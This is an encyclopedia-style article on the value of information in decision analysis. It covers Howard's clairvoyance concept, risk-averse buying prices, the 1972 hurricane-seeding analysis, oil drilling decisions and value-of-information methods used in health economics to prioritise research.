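When the expected gain is zero, the choice is so close that learning either factor settles it, and much of the information from the second is redundant. When the expected gain is 200, the company will accept unless it gets very bad news, which seldom comes from one factor alone but may come from both together.

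This makes research harder to plan. If each factor cost 7 to study and the expected gain were 200, neither study would be worth buying alone, but the two together would be worth 16.7 and cost 14. A company that valued the factors one at a time would buy neither study. *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* finds that in a large proportion of decision problems, the values are not even approximately additive.

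### What a risk-averse buyer should pay

For someone who does not value money linearly, the value of information is the break-even fee f that solves

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(v(a, s) − f) = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(v(a, s)).

Here U is the utility of money, v(a, s) includes the buyer's existing wealth, and e is what the information reveals. Decision analysts call f the *buying price*. The fee is inside the utility function because the buyer pays it whatever happens, and having less money may change how the buyer feels about the remaining risk.

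The equation reduces to a subtraction when U is linear, in which case f is the EVSI, and when U is the exponential function U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where ρ is the person's *risk tolerance*. Someone with a risk tolerance of $3,000 would just about accept an even chance of winning $3,000 or losing $1,500. When U is exponential, taking f from every payoff lowers the *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that the person would accept in place of the gamble, by exactly f. The buying price f is therefore the certainty equivalent with free information minus the certainty equivalent without it. With other utility functions, this subtraction may not give the buying price.

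*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example with two departments of one organisation. The first can do nothing or take an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The second can have $1,000 for certain or take a gamble that pays $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise. Each can ask a clairvoyant how its gamble would turn out. The figures below assume a risk tolerance of $3,000.

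| | Buying price, linear utility | Buying price, risk-averse | Rise in expected utility, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First department | $500 | $459 | 0.142 |
| Second department | $300 | $623 | 0.123 |

Risk aversion lowers the amount the first department would pay the clairvoyant and doubles the amount the second would pay. Without the clairvoyant, the cautious first department would do nothing, so paying the fee is a new gamble in which it gets nothing back half the time. The second department would gamble anyway, and the clairvoyant protects it from losing $2,000. Cautious people therefore do not always value information more.

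The last column shows why the units matter. The first department's information looks better when measured by expected utility, but the second department would pay more for its own. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the utility measure to Raiffa and Schlaifer's book and the buying price to a 1967 paper by Howard. It advises organisations that are not risk-neutral against using the utility measure to compare departments.

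### When free information does harm

The firm in the bidding problem profits from the clairvoyant partly because its rival doesn't know about the arrangement. A rival who found out would realise that the firm was going to undercut any bid above 1/2, and would have good reason to bid lower. If the rival halved its bids, so that they lay between 0 and 1, the firm would still see each one before bidding, but its expected profit would be only 12/96, compared with 27/96 in the original problem without the clairvoyant. The firm would be about $156,000 worse off even though the information was free, and would be willing to pay to convince the rival that it cannot see the bids.

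The theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility assumes that observing a state doesn't change it. Here the state is the rival's bid, which the rival lowers because the firm is looking. Once the rival has reacted, the firm still does better by looking, since it would expect only 6/96 if it faced the lower bids without seeing them. All the harm comes from the rival's reaction, so the firm would lose nothing by looking in secret. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* treats this reaction as a main difference between competitive and other decisions, and uses game theory to extend the concept of the value of information to cover it.

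The problem is different when the decision maker's own acts affect the state. Suppose a company will take in $100,000 if sales are high and nothing if they are low. A $20,000 advertising campaign would raise the chance of high sales from 50% to 80%. The expected profit is $60,000 with advertising and $50,000 without it, so the company should advertise.

The 80% chance of high sales applies only if the company advertises, so a clairvoyant cannot say whether sales will be high until the company has made its choice. If the company overlooks this, it might reason that a yes would let it skip the campaign and earn $100,000, and that a no would also let it save the cost of the campaign. With an 80% chance of a yes, it would expect $80,000, and the clairvoyant's answer would seem to be worth $20,000.

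The company can instead ask what sales would be both with and without the campaign. If the campaign never reduces sales, there is a 50% chance that sales will be high either way, a 30% chance that they will be high only with advertising, and a 20% chance that they will be low either way. If the company could learn which of these is true before deciding, it would expect 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $80,000 = $74,000. The answer is worth $14,000, so a company that paid $18,000 for it because of the first calculation would be $4,000 worse off on average. The formulas for the value of information use one set of prior probabilities for every act, so they work only if the states are defined so that no act can change them.

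### Who deserves the credit

Some writers credit Howard with the whole idea. Sam Savage (2023), in *The Value of Information in War*, says that Howard invented information value theory in 1966. But Savage's example is an ordinary calculation of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the value of a perfect weather forecast to someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer's 1959 textbook for this way of valuing information in money. The term "expected value of perfect information" also appears in the table of contents of the 1961 book, five years before Howard's paper.

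Howard also did not need new mathematics to value a single factor. His formula is Raiffa and Schlaifer's EVSI with the factor's true value in place of a sample result. Matheson and his co-authors, who knew Howard well, describe decision analysis as built on statistical decision theory.

Howard extended the concept beyond sampling by showing that a decision maker can put a price on resolving any uncertain factor, even one that nobody could sample, such as a rival's sealed bid. He also showed that the value of learning several independent factors together need not equal the sum of their separate values, and in later work he put a money value on information for risk-averse buyers. The EVPI was an upper limit on the value of all research on a decision, and clairvoyance gave a separate limit for each factor.

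## Use in operations research, decision analysis and health economics

In 1972 Howard applied his method to a public decision in *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*, published in *Science* with James Matheson and D. Warner North. North (2002) recalls in *Reflections on Planning and Analysis for Extreme Events* that the work led to a briefing for President Nixon's science adviser. North believes the work was one of the first uses of value of information on a major public policy question.

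### Seeding hurricanes

In 1962 the US government set up Project Stormfury to test whether aircraft could weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them. Silver iodide freezes supercooled water, which is liquid below its normal freezing point. Scientists hoped this would strengthen the clouds just outside the eyewall, the ring of cloud around the storm's centre, so that a wider eyewall formed and the strongest winds slowed. Even a 10% reduction would have been worthwhile, according to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. After two seedings of Hurricane Debbie in 1969, its winds fell by about 30% and 15%.

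The hurricane researcher Chris Landsea notes that the tests took place over the Atlantic, far from land. Howard, Matheson and North asked whether the government should seed a hurricane heading for the coast. They combined records of how unseeded hurricanes change with judgements about three theories: that seeding weakens storms on average (49% probability), has no effect (49%) or strengthens them (2%). They used these to calculate the following probabilities for a typical storm in the 12 hours before landfall.

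| Change in strongest wind | Property damage ($ million) | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 336 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| +16% | 191 | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| None | 100 | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| −16% | 47 | 25.5% | 20.6% |
| −34% | 16 | 17.2% | 5.4% |

The expected damage is $116 million without seeding and $94 million with it, and seeding costs only about $250,000. But a seeded storm has an 18% chance of getting stronger, and the public might then blame the government for damage that nature would have done anyway. Howard, Matheson and North therefore added a cost for responsibility, which reached half the property damage in the worst case. This raised the expected cost of seeding to about $111 million, only about $5 million better than doing nothing. Klima, Morgan and colleagues also stress this difference between a natural disaster and one that someone has altered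 in *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (2011).

The responsibility cost makes research much more valuable. If only property damage and the price of seeding counted, seeding would be a serious mistake only if it strengthened storms, which was unlikely, and learning which theory was true would be worth about $1.5 million per storm. With the responsibility cost included, seeding is also an expensive mistake if it has no effect. Learning the true theory is then worth about $14 million, and one more experimental seeding is worth about $3 million. Howard, Matheson and North concluded that the government should permit seeding in emergencies and encourage more experiments.

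Some officials welcomed this way of thinking, including Myron Tribus, an assistant secretary at the US Commerce Department. He complained that experimenters were flying about half their missions without seeding to get randomised results. In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, he accepted that the statistics were valid but objected to following them regardless of expense, and called decision analysis "a more useful tool".

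*Science* printed critical letters and the authors' replies. The statistician Frederick Mosteller later reprinted the whole exchange, and in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* he called these materials "far cries" from an analysis that could guide research funding. Such an analysis would have to include losses in one region that offset gains in another, lawsuits, international disputes and the chance that research would succeed. Howard, Matheson and North had analysed a narrower problem, the choice facing a government with one storm approaching.

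The theory behind seeding turned out to be wrong. By the mid-1980s, observations of unseeded hurricanes had shown that they contain too much natural ice and too little supercooled water for seeding to have much prospect of working. They had also shown that hurricanes naturally change in the ways scientists had expected seeding to change them. Resources' *Hurricane modification* says, for instance, that Stormfury's director reported changes in Hurricane Ginger's structure after it was seeded in 1971. Nobody could tell such changes from ordinary behaviour. Stormfury ended in 1983.

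The 1972 analysis had given a 49% probability to seeding having no effect, but it overestimated how much an experiment could reveal. If natural changes look like the effects of seeding, the results from Debbie were weaker evidence than the analysis assumed, and another seeding would have been worth less than $3 million. Observations of unseeded storms settled the matter. Any calculated value of information depends on the analyst's probabilities for each result under each theory, and the calculation does not test whether those probabilities are right.

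### Oil and gas

Oil companies face the wildcatter's problem on a larger scale. In Peel (2016), in *Prospect risk, pot odds, and efficient drill or no-drill decision making*, a geologist who spent 28 years at BP and BHP argues that companies often put off drilling to refine estimates that would not change their decision. In one of his examples, a dry hole costs $100 million, a discovery is worth $250 million and the estimated chance of success is 40%. Drilling breaks even at a chance of

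100 / (100 + 250) ≈ 29%.

Suppose further study could move the estimate only as far as 35% or 45%. The company would drill in either case, so the study has no value for this decision, even though the EVPI is 0.6 × $100 million = $60 million. A lease may also expire while the company waits.

Peel makes an exception for auctions and other deals in which the company chooses how much to offer. The best bid changes whenever the estimate does, as it did in Howard's bidding problem, so a more precise estimate is useful. Peel bases his account of how companies behave on his own experience with hundreds of prospects, and he did not measure how common the mistake is.

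### Claxton's two decisions

Health economists have made the most systematic use of the concept. They usually measure health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. A treatment's *net benefit* is

NB = λ × QALYs − cost,

where λ is the amount the health service will pay for one QALY. In 2021, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, gave the figure used by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) as around £20,000 to £30,000. Converting health to money in this way puts every treatment on one scale, so the formulas for EVPI and EVSI apply without alteration.

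Karl Claxton, an economist at the University of York, argued in *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999) that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the difference. Health services often refused a new treatment unless a trial had shown a statistically significant advantage over the old one. But patients have to be treated while the evidence is incomplete, and refusing the new treatment means giving them the old one. If the new treatment has the higher expected net benefit, refusing it makes patients worse off on average. Claxton argued that the uncertainty should affect only the separate decision of whether to pay for more research.

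In *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, Sadique, Harrison and colleagues (2015) analysed a British trial of 734 people having major abdominal surgery. Doctors gave half of them fluids and a heart drug according to measurements of how much blood the heart was pumping, and gave the others usual care. In the first six months the new method saved about £404 per patient and added roughly 0.01 QALYs, a net benefit of £580 at £20,000 per QALY. Over a lifetime the estimated net benefit was £4,168 per patient, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −£3,063 to £11,398.

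Since the interval includes zero, someone using the conventional test would keep usual care and give up an expected £4,168 per patient. Claxton's rule is to adopt the new method, which has an 87% chance of being the better choice, and to consider whether the 13% chance that it is worse justifies another trial. The interval implies a standard deviation of about £3,690. Sadique and colleagues assumed a normal distribution, for which the normal-loss formula gives an EVPI of about £240 per patient.

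Research costs the same however many patients benefit from it, so analysts multiply the EVPI per patient by the number of patients whose treatment it could affect. Sadique and colleagues counted five years of future patients and discounted later years at 3.5%. If there were 10,000 patients a year, this would equal about 46,700 patients today, and the total EVPI, which is the upper limit on research spending, would be about £11 million. The number of years is a guess about how long the decision will matter, and a better treatment may arrive sooner.

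### When adoption is hard to reverse

The main objection to Claxton's rule is that the two decisions may not be separate. Once a health service has adopted a treatment, doctors and patients may refuse to join a trial that could assign some patients to the old one, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for the trial. Hospitals may also have spent money on equipment and training that they cannot recover if the treatment turns out to be worse. Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan developed this argument in 2007 and pointed out that waiting for a trial can be worth more than adopting at once.

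Suppose treatment A has an expected net benefit of £12,000 per patient and treatment B £13,000, and knowing which was better would raise the expected net benefit to £15,000. A trial would show which is better, but the health service would have to keep using A for the 2,000 patients who need treatment during the trial. Another 10,000 patients will come later. Adopting B now brings an expected 12,000 × £13,000 = £156 million. Waiting brings an expected 2,000 × £12,000 + 10,000 × £15,000 = £174 million, minus the cost of the trial. The health service should wait if the trial costs less than £18 million, even though B is the better choice on present evidence.

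The reply is that these effects belong in the calculation. Adopting a treatment can mean losing the chance of a trial and spending money on equipment that nobody can resell. An analyst who counts these losses still compares expected values and still has no use for a significance test, but can no longer simply adopt whatever has the highest expected net benefit today. Claxton and his colleagues took this approach in later work for NICE, which can recommend a treatment "only in research", so that patients receive it only as part of a study.

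### Calculating the value from simulations

A model of a treatment may have dozens of uncertain inputs, such as death rates, hospital costs and side effects. Analysts give each input a probability distribution, draw a random value for each one, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The table shows five equally likely draws, with net benefits in thousands of pounds per patient. It also shows one of the inputs, whether the effect of treatment B lasts more than a year.

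| Draw | Effect lasts? | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | Yes | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | Yes | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | No | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | No | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Average | | 12 | 13 | 15 |

Someone choosing now should take B and expect 13, while someone who knew which draw was true would expect 15. The EVPI is therefore 2, or £2,000 per patient, which comes to £20 million for 10,000 patients. Calculating the EVPI takes no extra runs of the model, because the simulation already contains all the numbers needed.

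The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is Howard's value of clairvoyance, applied to one input or a group of inputs. If the effect lasts, A averages 11 and B averages 13.3, so B is better. If it does not, A averages 13.5 and B averages 12.5, so A is better. Choosing after learning whether the effect lasts gives an average of 0.6 × 13.3 + 0.4 × 13.5 = 13.4. The EVPPI is 0.4, or £400 per patient, which is a fifth of the EVPI.

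Sorting the draws into groups works here because the input has only two values. An input such as a death rate has a different value in every draw, so each group would contain a single draw, with nothing to average. The traditional solution was a nested simulation. The analyst fixed the death rate at one value, ran the model perhaps 1,000 times while varying the other inputs, found the best treatment, and then repeated this for 1,000 other death rates. That takes about a million runs for one input. Using fewer runs for each value makes the result too high on average, because picking the highest of several noisy averages favours treatments that did well by chance.

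EVSI needed even more computing. For each draw, the analyst simulated the data that a proposed study might produce, updated the probabilities of all the inputs by Bayes' rule, and ran the model many times with the new probabilities.

Regression methods, which spread in the 2010s, reuse the original draws. For each treatment, the analyst plots net benefit against the death rate and fits a smooth curve. The curve's height at a given death rate estimates the average net benefit at that rate, with the other inputs still uncertain. Draws with similar death rates thus replace the groups in the table. To get the EVPPI, the analyst averages the height of the higher curve across all draws and subtracts the best overall average net benefit. For EVSI, the analyst simulates one set of study data for each draw and fits the curve to a summary of the data, such as the difference in death rates between two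 groups. A calculation that once took days may take seconds, but its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits.

The value of information should be calculated jointly for inputs that a single study would inform. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a city that halves the fine-particle pollution from its traffic, which they estimate would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. Four inputs to their model describe how the risk of stroke rises with pollution. These are highly correlated, and data on the relationship would inform all four, so a separate value for each would not correspond to any real study.

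The same example shows how to value information when nobody has yet proposed a policy. The task is then to report an estimate, and analysts measure the benefit of research by how much they expect it to reduce the estimate's variance. This measure identifies the inputs that make the estimate uncertain, but it does not give a sum of money to compare with the cost of a study.

### How large a trial should be

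The surgical trial can also illustrate the choice of sample size. Suppose its 734 patients provide all the present evidence, another trial would measure the same net benefit, and there are 10,000 eligible patients a year for five years. Suppose also that a new trial costs £500,000 to set up and £2,000 per patient. The method that Raiffa and Schlaifer used for normal distributions gives these values, in millions of pounds:

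| Patients in new trial | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,750 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2,500 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 4,500 | 8.6 | 9.5 | −0.9 |

A trial of about 1,750 patients is best. The last row shows the size that a conventional calculation would require for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of £4,168 at the 5% significance level. A trial of that size would cost more than its results are worth.

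These figures apply only if the results arrive at once. If the trial takes two years, only the patients in the last three years benefit from it, and no size of trial is worth its cost: even the best one loses about £0.2 million. If the health service has already adopted the new method, the trial has a further cost, because half its patients would go back to usual care and give up an expected £4,168 each. For 1,750 patients this adds about £3.6 million, which is more than the net gain in the table. An analyst who leaves out delay and the losses to patients in the trial can therefore recommend a study that costs more than it is worth.

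### How far official bodies use it

The Netherlands has gone furthest, with 2016 guidelines for economic evaluation that call for an estimate of the EVPI. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure* (Albuquerque de Almeida, Corro Ramos and colleagues, 2022) followed the Dutch guidelines and compared usual care with two forms of home monitoring. Monitoring with an algorithm that predicts hospital admissions cost €27,712 per QALY gained, well below the Dutch limit of €80,000, and had a 96% chance of being cost-effective.

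That 96% probability of being cost-effective is not enough to show whether more research is worthwhile, which also depends on how much patients would lose if the choice were wrong and how many patients there are. About 239,000 people in the Netherlands have heart failure, so every €10 of EVPI per patient amounts to about €2.4 million. Analysts have to work this out when they report the EVPI, but readers have to do it themselves when they are given only the probability.

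In 2020 ISPOR, the main professional society for health economics, published two non-binding reports on good practice. One explains how value of information can guide decisions about research, and the other covers how to calculate it. NICE's 2022 manual does not require companies to submit a value of information analysis when they ask NICE to approve a drug, although English and Scottish researchers developed many of the methods.

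Value of information is used less consistently outside the assessment of treatments. Jackson and colleagues describe the methods as well established in health economics but not routine in models of how transport or pollution affects health. North wrote in 2002 that business and engineering schools taught the method but people rarely used it, especially in public safety. In its 1997 report on toxic substances, a presidential and congressional commission cited only one work on value of information, a study of arsenic by North and his colleagues.

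There is little published evidence that these analyses change which research gets funded. In 2006, Claxton and Mark Sculpher described British pilot projects in which analysts working for public bodies calculated the value of proposed research. The pilots showed that the work was feasible. Showing that it affected funding would require a record of which studies a funder intended to support before seeing the calculations and which it supported afterwards.
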